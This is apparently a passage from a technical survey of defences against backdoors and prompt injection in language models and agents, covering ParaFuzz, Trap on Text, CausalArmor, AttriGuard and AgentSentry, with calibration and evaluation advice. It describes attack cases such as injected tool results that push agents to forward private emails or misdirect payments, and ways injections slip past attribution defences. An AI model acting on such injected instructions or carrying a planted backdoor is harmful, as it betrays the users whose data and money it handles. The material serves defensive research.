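In a later test, Yan, Zhang and colleagues got very different results, reporting average F1 scores of 0.80 for ONION, 0.36 for STRIP and 0.12 for RAP in *ParaFuzz*. They attribute RAP's failure partly to having few clean texts for setting the threshold, 20 per model in most of their tests. Some triggers in those tests also worked only in a certain part of the text, and inserting RAP's word could push them out of position.

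Those explanations don't fully account for the gap. Both papers tested a backdoor called embedding poisoning on IMDb reviews. RAP caught 99.5% of these attacks in the tests by Yang and colleagues and 11% in the ParaFuzz tests, where it also had more false positives. The near-perfect figures are therefore best treated as what RAP can achieve in a favourable setup. A builder can check whether it works in their own setup by planting a few known triggers in a copy of the model.

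ParaFuzz relies on removing the trigger. ChatGPT rewords the text, and the detector flags the text if the classifier's label changes. Rewording keeps the meaning, so a clean text should keep its label, whereas a triggered text should return to its true label once the trigger is gone.

When simply asked to paraphrase, ChatGPT changed too little of the text to remove some triggers, including the word "likelihood" and a biblical style. ParaFuzz therefore tries many variants of the instruction and keeps those that best separate clean texts from texts with artificial triggers. One successful instruction asked for text that sounded like a schoolgirl gossiping.

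The method had an F1 of 0.90 on style triggers, compared with 0.58 for ONION, 0.15 for RAP and 0.14 for STRIP. On sentence-structure triggers it caught 66% of attacks, while the other three caught at most 6%. The method requires a call to a large language model for every input.

### Trap on Text for models that read images and text

Some models answer questions about images in free text. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, a 2026 conference paper by Rong, Huang and colleagues, looks for visual triggers in such models. In its scenario, a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads poisoned training data, and the model then replies "I can't answer this question" whenever an image contains the trigger.

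Their detector, Trap on Text, leaves the image alone and destroys the question:

1. Let the model answer the original question, and record the next-token entropy at each token of the answer.
2. Replace every token of the question with a random one, and let the model answer again about the same image.
3. Check whether the two answers share a phrase of at least a set length. If they don't, accept the input.
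4. If they do, compute the difference between the average entropies of the original answer $a$ and the new answer $\tilde{a}$:

$$\mathrm{CDG} = |\bar{H}(a) - \bar{H}(\tilde{a})|$$

5. Report a backdoor if this confidence drift gap is below a threshold.

A normal model asked "How many cats are there?" might answer "Two cats" with an average entropy of 0.1 nats. If we replace the question with a meaningless string, the answer should change and become less certain, perhaps with an entropy of 2 nats. If the image contains a trigger, the model gives the same refusal to both prompts, with nearly the same entropy.

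Trap on Text and ConfGuard both detect planted answers by their unusual certainty, but Trap on Text also tests whether that certainty depends on the question. It should not flag a model that recites a licence on request, because the model will stop reciting it if random tokens replace the request. The test works because the trigger is in the image. In a text-only model, replacing every token would also destroy the trigger.

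Rong and colleagues tested the models LLaVA and InternVL on two sets of questions with two kinds of visual trigger. The attacks succeeded 91% to 100% of the time without a defence and at most 0.3% of the time with Trap on Text, which changed accuracy on clean questions by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Three methods that try to clean the image left success rates of 69% or more. When 1% of the training data was poisoned instead of 10%, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded despite Trap on Text.

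They also tried planted answers that varied in wording, which makes shared phrases less likely. Trap on Text still reduced the success rate from at least 98% to below 5%. In another variant, the trigger combined a mark in the image with an unrelated word in the question. This attack's success rate fell from 32% to 4% with one kind of mark and from 22% to below 1% with the other. One would expect the attack to evade the defense because the random tokens replace the word, but perhaps the mark alone was often enough to activate the backdoor.

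Both test sets contain ordinary questions about diagrams and school science. A model without a backdoor might also refuse to discuss a violent or private image regardless of the question, and Trap on Text could wrongly flag this as a backdoor. A builder should include such images when setting the threshold.

### The cost of extra runs and the difficulty of open-ended answers

All these detectors run the model more than once per input. For a text of $n$ words and a method that makes $N$ altered copies, the cost is:

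| Method | Work for each input |
|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 1 run plus 1 for each simplification, or 3 to 4 in the best combinations |
| Noise test | $N + 1$ runs |
| WDR | $n + 1$ runs |
| FGWS | 2 runs |
| STRIP | $N + 1$ runs |
| RAP | 2 runs, only for texts in the protected class |
| Trap on Text | 2 complete answers |

RAP needs far less computation than ONION on a 200-word review, because ONION recalculates the perplexity for every word. A graphics processor can handle the altered copies of the review together, which shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. Running the model 200 extra times may be practical for a small classifier, but it usually isn't for a large language model that has to write an answer each time.

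A fixed set of classes also makes the shift easy to define. The classifier returns probabilities for the same few classes before and after the alteration, so the detector can subtract one set from the other. The detector can also check whether the label has changed, and the defender can name the class an attacker would want.

Free text lacks these advantages. "Yes, it's safe" and "It is safe" mean the same but have different tokens at every position. Once two answers differ in one token, the model predicts later tokens from different preceding text, so comparing the distributions position by position no longer isolates the effect of altering the input. Answers to benign requests also depend on details. Changing "Paris" to "Rome" in a request for restaurants should change nearly every name in the answer, but not the label from a classifier that sorts requests by topic.

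One way around the different wordings is to keep the first answer and ask how probable it would have been after the altered input. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the average shift is

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}) - \log p(a_t \mid x', a_{<t})\right]$$

This takes one extra run of the model over the altered input and the existing answer, without generating a second answer. A planted answer should have an $S$ near zero if the trigger survives a strong alteration. An ordinary answer should have a larger $S$, but mostly because of its first few tokens, since the model can often predict later tokens from earlier ones. After "The capital of France is", for example, the model will predict "Paris" even if the altered question was about something else. A detector should use the largest shifts as well as the average, because averaging over a long answer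 can hide a clear change at its beginning.

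## Removing parts of an agent's context and measuring how its next action changes

An agent's next action is usually a tool call, which is a short command with a few arguments, such as a payment with an amount and a recipient. This often makes it easier to score than a free-text answer. The defender can remove part of the context and calculate how probable the same command would be without it.

Removing parts of the context can expose injections that neither perplexity nor wording reveals. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) gives an example that got past PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model removes injected instructions from tool results. The injected text described a company procedure for new employees that included collecting the messages from every Slack channel and sending them to an outside website for an audit. It reads like ordinary office prose, and a similar sentence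 in a real staff handbook could be harmless. It does harm only when an agent acts on it although the user asked for something else.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Readable Before Actionable* that a test of a model's internal state may distinguish instructions from data without identifying what would change the model's next action. It is more useful to ask whether the action depends on the user's request or on untrusted material.

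### How CausalArmor scores a proposed action

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, answer this question by leave-one-out attribution. They remove one part of the context at a time, much as Word-level Differential Reaction removes single words from a classifier's input. For a proposed action $Y$, a context $C$ and a part $X$ of that context, the shift is

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

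Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent proposes to forward a private file to a stranger:

| Context | Probability of the action | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.9 | – |
| Without the user's request | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Without the email | 0.02 | 3.81 |

The agent would probably forward the file even without a request from the user, but it would rarely do so without the email, so the email is causing the action.

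CausalArmor applies this measure as follows:

1. Wait until the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message, writing a file or running code. Searches and other read-only actions go ahead unchecked.
2. Compute the shift for the user's request and for each tool result in the context.
3. Divide every shift by the number of tokens in the action, which gives $\bar{\Delta}_U$ for the request and $\bar{\Delta}_S$ for each tool result $S$.
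4. Flag every tool result for which $\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau$.

With the default margin, $\tau = 0$, CausalArmor flags a tool result if it influences the action more than the request does. A higher margin flags more tool results, and a very high one flags them all. If the action in the example has 20 tokens, the shifts per token are about 0.006 and 0.19. Dividing by the length doesn't change which tool results are flagged at $\tau = 0$, because it scales both shifts equally, but it helps a builder use the same nonzero margin for short and long actions.

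If removing the request changes the agent's next action only slightly, Kim and colleagues don't treat that alone as suspicious. The agent may simply have lost track of its task, without any tool result having a large influence on the action.

Many commercial models don't let customers compute the probability of a given action, so CausalArmor uses a smaller proxy model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The proxy scores the agent's action in all versions of the context in one batch. With ten tool results, there are 12 versions: the complete context, one without the request, and ten that each leave out a different tool result. Processing them together keeps the delay short, but the total computation grows with the number of tool results.

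After an alarm, another language model is given the user's request and the proposed tool, and rewrites the flagged tool results to delete injected instructions while keeping relevant facts. CausalArmor then replaces the reasoning that the agent wrote after the first flagged result with a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again. If the old reasoning stayed, the agent might still act on its earlier note that it "must" make a payment. Leaving it in place raised the average attack success rate from 0.29% to 1.75%.

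Kim and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds during a task of $T$ steps with $M$ possible malicious actions:

$$P(\text{success}) \le T \cdot M \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's preference for the correct action when the cleaned passages are absent, and $\gamma$ is the additional preference they create when present. Both are differences in log-probability. With ten steps, five malicious actions and $\beta + \gamma = 8$, the bound is 1.7%. With $\beta + \gamma = 3$, it is above 1, so it is uninformative. The derivation assumes the cleaning works, so it can't show that the detector will flag an attack. It also counts malicious tools, but an attacker may instead use the correct payment tool with the wrong recipient.

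### Results on AgentDojo and DoomArena

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated agents for banking, Slack, travel and office work. Kim and colleagues used its standard injection and two others that imitate system notices and error messages. They compared CausalArmor with repeating the user's request, with two trained classifiers (DeBERTa and PiGuard), and with systems that check or clean material throughout a task. The table gives the results with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, averaging the attack figures over the three injections:

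| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Relative time, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 1.00 | 90.0% | 6.5% |
| Repeated request | 92.8% | 1.16 | 89.6% | 4.4% |
| DeBERTa | 58.8% | 1.04 | 56.2% | 3.5% |
| PiGuard | 65.0% | 1.06 | 29.0% | 0.7% |
| DRIFT | 81.1% | 5.82 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78 | 83.6% | 0.2% |
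| CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 87.7% | 0.1% |

CausalArmor stopped nearly all attacks and was faster than PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result. But when there was no attack, the agent's task completion rate was about six percentage points lower with CausalArmor than with no defence, and seven points lower on Claude Sonnet 4. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker agent, the completion rate rose from 53.6% to 56.3%, and the average attack success rate fell from 17.2% to 0.5%.

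Gemini 3 Pro resisted most AgentDojo attacks without any defence, so the second benchmark, DoomArena, was a harder test. It simulates a shop assistant attacked by a language model, which writes injections to suit the conversation and can overwrite or delete product information that the agent needs. CausalArmor lowered the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%, while task completion without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. PiGuard lowered the attack success rate to 5.6%, but task completion fell to 55.1%. The attacker adapted its injections to the conversation but did not design them specifically to evade CausalArmor.

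Neither experiment included a perplexity filter. In the earlier Gemini test, such a filter caught none of the injections written in natural language, so it would probably have missed many of these too.

### Rerunning the agent with AttriGuard and AgentSentry

AttriGuard starts from a similar measure. He and colleagues define the control effect of the tool results on a call $c$ as

$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

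$p^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability in a context where the tool results still supply facts but can no longer steer the agent. AttriGuard works with models that return only text, so it reruns the agent and checks whether an equivalent tool call appears again, rather than calculating these probabilities.

For the rerun, a language model rewrites the tool results. By default, it turns structured data, such as JSON, into ordinary sentences and removes direct address, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims that one action is necessary for another. The rerun keeps the agent's earlier actions unchanged because otherwise small differences in planning could accumulate and look like the effect of an injection.

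AttriGuard then looks for a call to the same tool. If the arguments match apart from minor formatting differences, AttriGuard allows the original call. If only the tool matches, another language model judges whether the original call is consistent with the user's task. AttriGuard blocks calls that fail the test and tells the agent to continue with the user's request. The agent keeps using the original tool results, because rewritten ones can lose details. In one test, an agent that worked only from rewritten results completed 54% of tasks under attack, compared with 67% when AttriGuard used the rewritten results only for checking.

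He and colleagues report no successful attacks against AttriGuard in their main AgentDojo tests, which covered four kinds of injection. Without a defence, the average attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 16.9%. When there was no attack, AttriGuard raised task completion from 57.6% to 67.4% on this model but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama 3.3. Under attack, an agent with AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended one. None of the 13 other defences in the study was a perplexity filter.

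Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, vary both the user's request and the tool result. After a tool returns something, AgentSentry can compare the agent's proposals under four conditions:

| | Original tool result | Cleaned tool result |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Normal proposal | Does the same proposal remain? |
| Audit question | What does the text try to make the agent do? | Does that action disappear? |

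The audit question is whether any words in the tool result are meant to direct the agent and, if so, which ones. AgentSentry removes those words to make the cleaned version. It doesn't carry out any action proposed in the extra runs.

Its main score is the share of normal runs that propose action $a$ minus the share that still do so after cleaning:

$$S^L = \hat{p}_{\text{original}}(a) - \hat{p}_{\text{cleaned}}(a)$$

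AgentSentry raises an alarm if this score is positive and cleaning removes the action found by the audit question. It can also raise one when the scores change over three successive tool results, or when an action revealed in an audit appears later.

In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted to arrange a lunch, but a calendar entry contained an instruction to read and forward private emails. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and then creating the lunch event, and it still proposed both actions when its context was cleaned. Its third proposal was to read the unread emails, which it no longer proposed after the cleaning. AgentSentry stopped only this third action, and the agent finished arranging the lunch. On office tasks under attack, the agent completed 92.3% with AgentSentry, but only 55.4% with a version that stopped the task at every alarm. No attacks succeeded against either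 version.

CausalArmor uses token probabilities, AttriGuard compares actions, and AgentSentry is designed to estimate action frequencies. But AgentSentry's published tests used one deterministic run per condition, so each frequency was either 0 or 1. This can hide a partial influence. If cleaning lowers an action's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the action may remain the most likely one and appear in both runs, giving a score of zero, while the log-probability shift would be 0.55. Repeated random runs could also reveal the difference, but measuring a rare action takes many runs, since an action with a probability of 0.02 appears on average once in 50. Rerunning has the advantage of testing the actual agent instead of a proxy.

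Zhang and colleagues ran all three defences on the same AgentDojo data, with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max as agents. The table averages the results over the three models. An intervention means that the defence wrongly acted during a benign task, whether or not the agent still completed it:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack | Benign tasks with an intervention |
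|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 49.4% | 78.7% | 0% |
| CausalArmor | 12.4% | 52.5% | 69.4% | 56.4% |
| AttriGuard | 4.3% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 3.8% |

CausalArmor and AttriGuard did much worse here than in their own developers' tests. Attacks on CausalArmor succeeded most often when the injection resembled documentation and named the tool and arguments to use. The agent models and some of the attacks also differed from those Kim and colleagues used. For AttriGuard, part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because He and colleagues had excluded 62 of 944 attack cases as outside their scope. Zhang and colleagues also had an interest in their own system doing well, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

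None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded against AgentSentry, but the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate still extends to 0.39%, and this applies only to attacks like those in the test. AgentSentry let through 11 attacks in 96 longer tasks, where the injection took effect after a delay, passed through the agent's memory or came in several pieces. On the same tasks, CausalArmor let through 37 and AttriGuard 71, which reverses the order of these two in the table.

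AgentSentry also took more than twice as long as an undefended agent on benign tasks (38.0 seconds compared with 17.1). Zhang and colleagues did not test a perplexity filter either.

### Legitimate dependence on untrusted text

Many useful tasks require an agent to act on material that someone else wrote. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the invoice should determine the amount and the account number. Suppose removing the user's request lowers the probability of the payment from 0.9 to 0.001, a shift of 6.8. If the invoice is removed instead, the scoring model has to predict the account number without seeing it. If the number has ten digits and the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1, those digits alone contribute a shift of about 23. CausalArmor would flag the invoice, even though the agent is doing what the user wants.

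Kim and colleagues found that in benign AgentDojo runs, privileged actions generally depended more on the request than on any tool result, so cases like the invoice may be a minority there. A false alarm doesn't have to spoil the task, because the cleaning model can keep the account number. But it adds a rewrite, which might remove something the agent needs. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) is about this problem of legitimate tool use that looks like an attack.

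A developer could score the choice of tool separately from the tool's arguments. When a user asks for a payment, the account number normally depends on the invoice, but the decision to pay should depend on the user's request. But ignoring the arguments would be unsafe, because an attack may change only the recipient of a payment the user requested.

Injected instructions are even harder to identify when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and "follow the instructions precisely". The notice announces a rent increase of 100, and an attacker has added a demand for a payment to someone else. Removing the file would make both actions unlikely, so the change in probability can't distinguish the real instruction from the injected one. The cleaning model removed the demand and kept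 the rent increase, and the agent continued with the correct task. The defence therefore depended on that model's judgement of the text, which leave-one-out attribution was supposed to make less necessary.

He and colleagues treat complete delegation as outside AttriGuard's scope. If a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit, the attacker can add a task. Partial delegation is easier to protect. A user might ask the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page may legitimately decide between Alice and Bob, but it could cause an email to Carol only by influencing the agent in some other way.

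An attacker can also exploit an action that would plausibly help the user. He et al. found that a remark that a certain website had more information could make an agent visit it. The agent still visited the site in AttriGuard's rerun because the visit fitted the user's task and the text contained no command for AttriGuard to weaken.

False facts cause a similar problem. If an attacker changes the account number on an invoice, there is no instruction to remove, and the agent's dependence on the invoice is legitimate. Zhang and colleagues adapted a set of attacks to AgentSentry, and the two that got through both presented a wrong recipient as an ordinary fact. To stop such attacks, an operator has to check the value against another source, such as a list of known accounts. Kim and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm high-risk actions, which also helps when a document has the user's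 permission to give instructions.

### Two passages that each suffice for the action

Leave-one-out scores can be low when an attacker puts the same instruction in two places. Suppose two emails both tell the agent to forward a file, and either one would be enough:

| Context | Probability of forwarding the file | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.95 | – |
| Without the user's request | 0.90 | 0.05 |
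| Without email A | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Without email B | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Without both emails | 0.02 | 3.86 |

At $\tau = 0$, CausalArmor would flag neither email, because removing the user's request causes a larger shift than removing either email alone. Removing both emails shows that together they are driving the action.

If an instruction is split into two necessary halves, removing either one prevents the action, so both show large shifts. Kim and colleagues argue that even attacks spread over several turns usually need one decisive passage, and report that CausalArmor handled such attacks on AgentDojo well. Their argument applies better to split instructions than to copied ones. They suggest testing groups of passages in future work.

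The simplest group test removes all untrusted passages at once and needs only one more version of the context. It would catch the two emails, but it also removes every fact in those passages that the agent legitimately needs. Testing every pair is more precise, but the number of tests grows quickly, and ten passages already form 45 pairs. Raising $\tau$ can also catch copies, but it causes more false alarms. AttriGuard avoids most of this problem because it rewrites all the tool results before its rerun. AgentSentry cleans selected material, so attacker text outside that selection can remain, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

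The agent's reasoning can repeat an instruction it read in a tool result. If the agent has already written "I need to forward this file" after reading an email, removing the email may hardly change its next action. Kim and colleagues measured a higher attack success rate when they left old reasoning in place, which shows that the instruction can still influence the agent after cleaning. A builder measuring a tool result's influence should therefore also remove the reasoning that followed it.

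### A proxy model that disagrees with the agent

A proxy can give the wrong answer if it responds to the context differently from the agent. Suppose an injection persuades the agent but has little effect on the proxy:

| Context | Agent's probability | Proxy's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| Without the user's request | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| Without the email | 0.02 | 0.008 |

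For the agent, the email has the larger shift, 3.81 compared with 0.12 for the request. For the proxy, the request has the larger shift, 0.92 compared with 0.22 for the email, so CausalArmor would let the action through. A weak proxy may also make the opposite error, failing to connect the user's request to an action it justifies and attributing the action to a document instead.

Kim and colleagues tested proxies from the Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters identified most attacks, and those above 12 billion came close to a perfect defence. Gemma models best balanced speed and security, perhaps because they are related to Gemini. The tests measured attack success and delay but did not check whether the proxy and the agent gave the same scores.

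Small proxies may work partly because many malicious actions contain details found only in the injection, such as the attacker's address. Even a proxy that would never send the email will assign that address a much higher probability when it appears in the context. This copying effect also causes the false alarm on the legitimate invoice. It doesn't help detect harmful actions that have no unusual arguments, such as deleting the user's latest file.

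A builder can check a proxy by using an open model as the agent and comparing the probability shifts in the two models. During operation, if the proxy assigns a very low probability to the agent's action in the complete context, it may not represent the agent well. The system could then rerun the agent itself before allowing a privileged action.

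## Setting the threshold and judging a reported result

A threshold copied from a paper rarely works for another service, because a detector's scores depend on the model, the system prompt and the text that users send. The builder has to set the threshold again using data from their own service.

### Calibrating on the service's own traffic

The procedure is the same for every detector that produces a score:

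1. Collect inputs from the deployment itself: user messages for a chatbot, or fetched emails and web pages for an agent.
2. Read the highest-scoring inputs and remove any real attacks.
3. Choose the FPR that the service can tolerate.
4. On one part of the sample, set the threshold so that only this share of inputs exceeds it.
5. Measure the FPR on the other part, both overall and by language, task and length.
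6. Repeat the procedure when the model, the system prompt or the mix of users changes.

Only the highest scores affect the threshold, so only the inputs with those scores need to be checked for attacks. Any attacks left in raise the threshold, and the detector misses attacks it could have caught at the chosen FPR. Strange but harmless inputs should stay in the sample, because similar inputs will cause false alarms later.

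A false-alarm rate can be misleading if the benign inputs used to measure it differ from those the filter will see in use. Shi and colleagues measured false alarms on 1,000 spam emails, each combined with ten user prompts. In tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a classifier based on ShieldGemma, a content-moderation model, flagged 82% of these cases. They suspect that spam resembles the harmful content ShieldGemma was trained to flag, so the classifier might do much better on an ordinary inbox. Because each email is reused, the 10,000 cases amount to only 1,000 for a filter that scores just the email. For the same reason, near-identical inputs should all go into the same part of a calibration sample.

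An overall false positive rate (FPR) can hide large differences between groups. If 95% of messages are in English, with an FPR of 0.5%, and 5% are in Welsh, with an FPR of 10.5%, the overall FPR is 1%. A separate threshold for Welsh would help, but a sample of 10,000 messages contains only 500 Welsh messages for setting it.

Changing the system prompt can shift the scores even if users send the same messages. CPD, for example, sets its baseline entropy from the system prompt. A new model can change the results even more. When Shi and colleagues put examples of injections into the prompt as a defence, the success rate of Actor Critic attacks fell by 9 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash and by 84 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their results on Gemini 2.0 often contradicted those on 1.5, so they recommend retesting defences on every new version.

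### How many benign inputs a low false positive rate requires

Suppose a detector flags one of 1,000 benign inputs. The estimated FPR is 0.1%, but it depends on a single input, and the true rate could be several times higher. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, assuming independent inputs:

| False alarms | Benign inputs | Estimated FPR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
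| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

A detector with a true FPR of 0.3% has a 20% chance of raising at most one false alarm in 1,000 inputs, which would make it appear to meet a 0.1% target.

Setting the threshold from so few inputs is just as uncertain. If the builder uses the highest of 1,000 benign scores as the threshold, the FPR on similar traffic will be about 0.1% on average, but in one calibration in 20 it will exceed 0.3%, whatever the distribution of the scores. A builder who needs an FPR near 0.1% should aim for tens of thousands of benign inputs.

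### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

ConfGuard, which looks for long runs of near-certain tokens, had a true positive rate of 99.3% and a false positive rate of 5.27% when Wang and colleagues tested it on UltraChat conversations. If a service received a million inputs, of which 1,000 were attacks, a detector with these rates would catch 993 attacks and also flag 52,647 of the 999,000 benign inputs. Only 1.9% of the 53,640 flagged inputs would be attacks.

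For half the alarms to be real, false alarms must be no more numerous than detected attacks:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.993}{0.999} \approx 0.1\%$$

This is about one fifty-third of the measured rate. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of attacks:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Real alarms at 5.27% FPR | FPR at which half the alarms are real |
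|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The first row corresponds to a balanced test set, so a detector with excellent results in a paper can still overwhelm an operator with false alarms in use. The true share of attacks is usually unknown. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used 4.2% in their simulated traffic because studies of deployment logs typically find that 3% to 10% of inputs are toxic or unsafe. Those figures include every kind of unsafe request, so optimised suffixes are probably much rarer. If a model has no backdoor, every ConfGuard alarm is false.

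If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the FPR is 5.27%, an operator who blocked every flagged input would wrongly refuse 53 benign requests for each attack stopped. Human review wouldn't be practical either. At one minute per alarm, reviewing the alarms from a million inputs would take 894 hours. An FPR of 0.1% would reduce that to about 33 hours.

Passing flagged inputs to a slower classifier is more realistic, because only 5.4% of the traffic would need the second check. Suppose that classifier catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the benign inputs. That would leave 894 real alarms (46%) and 1,053 false ones, which people could review.

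The tolerable FPR also depends on how many inputs each task involves. If an agent reads 50 web pages during a task, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 39%. If an alarm stops the agent, the operator should choose a tolerable rate per task and derive the rate per page from it.

### Checks for a published comparison

The following checks help to judge whether one detector is really better than another:

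| Check | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Both detectors face the same benign inputs | Crediting a detector for an easier test |
| The benign inputs are as improbable as the attacks | Mistaking unusual wording for evidence of an attack |
| The researchers did not tune thresholds on the test attacks | Reporting a score that new data won't reproduce |
| The test includes attack families absent from training and tuning | Mistaking recognition of known attacks for general detection |
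| The paper separates successful attacks from failed ones | Overlooking poor detection of the attacks that do harm |
| The paper gives TPR at a low, fixed FPR as well as AUROC and F1 | Choosing a detector that works only with too many false alarms |

A reported F1 score can depend more on the test data than on the detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared CPD with SPD, the first-token detector, on two sets of prompts. On their own earlier set, CPD had an F1 of 0.82 and SPD had 0.78. On the attacks released with SPD, CPD had 0.98 and SPD had 0.90. CPD scored higher on both sets, but comparing its 0.82 on the first with SPD's 0.90 on the second would wrongly suggest that SPD is better.

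Matching benign prompts to attacks by perplexity checks whether a detector responds to anything besides improbable text. But the choice of benign prompts affects the result even if the attacks stay the same. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues tripled the benign prompts' target perplexity in their smaller test on LLaMA-2-7B, the AUROC of 15-token windowed perplexity fell from 0.81 to 0.67. A good comparison therefore also includes a sample of ordinary traffic.

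Researchers can tune on the test data without intending to, for example by trying several window sizes and reporting the best. Suppose five sizes work equally well, and chance gives their F1 scores a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will be about 0.06 too high on average. This is as large as several of CPD's published leads over windowed perplexity, although the selection in those comparisons favoured the perplexity filter.

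Testing on an unseen attack family shows whether the detector generalises. In such a test, CPD lost its F1 lead at the standard setting. But an unseen family isn't necessarily an adaptive attack, so an evaluation should include both.

Separate rates for successful attacks can change which detector looks better. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, Shi and colleagues tested the ShieldGemma classifier and self-reflection, which asks the model itself whether its context contains an injection. The table gives the share that each flagged, first of all injections and then of those that would have succeeded:

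| Injection method | Self-reflection, all | Self-reflection, successful | Classifier, all | Classifier, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 65% | 96% | 64% | 60% |
| Beam Search | 69% | 99% | 71% | 70% |
| TAP | 88% | 91% | 89% | 70% |

Self-reflection and the classifier look about equally good when judged on all injections, but self-reflection is far better on the injections that would have worked. Self-reflection also had no false positives, while the classifier flagged 82% of benign cases, a higher rate than for the Actor Critic or Beam Search injections.

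AUROC can hide a similar difference. Suppose detector A scores 60% of attacks above every benign input and ranks the rest at random. Detector B scores every attack within the range of the top 40% of benign scores, but ranks attacks and benign inputs at random within that range. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but at an FPR of 1%, A catches 60% of attacks and B catches 2.5%.

F1 can make a detector look useful even when it can't tell adversarial inputs from normal ones. In the main CPD test, whole-prompt perplexity had an F1 of 0.67 on all six models, the same as flagging every input.

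### What each method needs

A detector's requirements can rule it out before accuracy matters. The table covers the main methods, leaving out the benign data that all of them need for calibration:

| Method | Needed from the protected model | Second model | Labelled attacks | Extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Nothing, if another model scores the text | Optional | No | None or one |
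| ONION | Nothing | Scoring model | No | One per word, plus one |
| CPD | Full distribution at each prompt token | No | Optional, for the threshold | None |
| SPD | Leading probabilities at the first answer tokens | No | Yes | None |
| FJD | Full logits at the first answer token | No | Yes, for the temperature | None |
| ConfGuard | Top-1 probability at each answer token | No | No | None |
| CleanGen | Probability of each answer token | Reference with the same tokens | No | Reference checks every four tokens |
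| WDR | Class logits | No | Yes | One per word |
| STRIP | Class probabilities | No | No | One per altered copy |
| RAP | Class probabilities and access to the weights | No | No | One |
| CausalArmor | Proposed action only | Proxy and cleaning model | No | One proxy run per version of the context |
| AttriGuard | Proposed action only | Rewriting model and judge | No | One or more agent reruns |

A second model also takes memory. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the protected model used 32.7 GB of GPU memory. GPT-2, which computed perplexity for two of the detectors, added 1.3 GB, and CleanGen's reference model added 7.1 GB.

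### Which probabilities a commercial interface returns

A customer who doesn't run the model can use only what the provider returns. OpenAI offers some probabilities, but not for every model. *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's Responses interface in late 2026, lists an optional output that gives each answer token's log-probability, along with likely alternatives and theirs. It lists no equivalent for prompt tokens. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a working request for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4.1 nano.

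Reasoning models are more restricted. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for another of its interfaces, warns that newer reasoning models in particular may not support every parameter. A post in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models in the GPT-5 series. However, users still obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 apparently returns them when reasoning is switched off.

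OpenAI also lists 23 October 2026 as the date it will shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, but gives no date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o mini. Candogan and colleagues tested SPD on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so from that date researchers can repeat only the GPT-4o mini test through OpenAI's interface.

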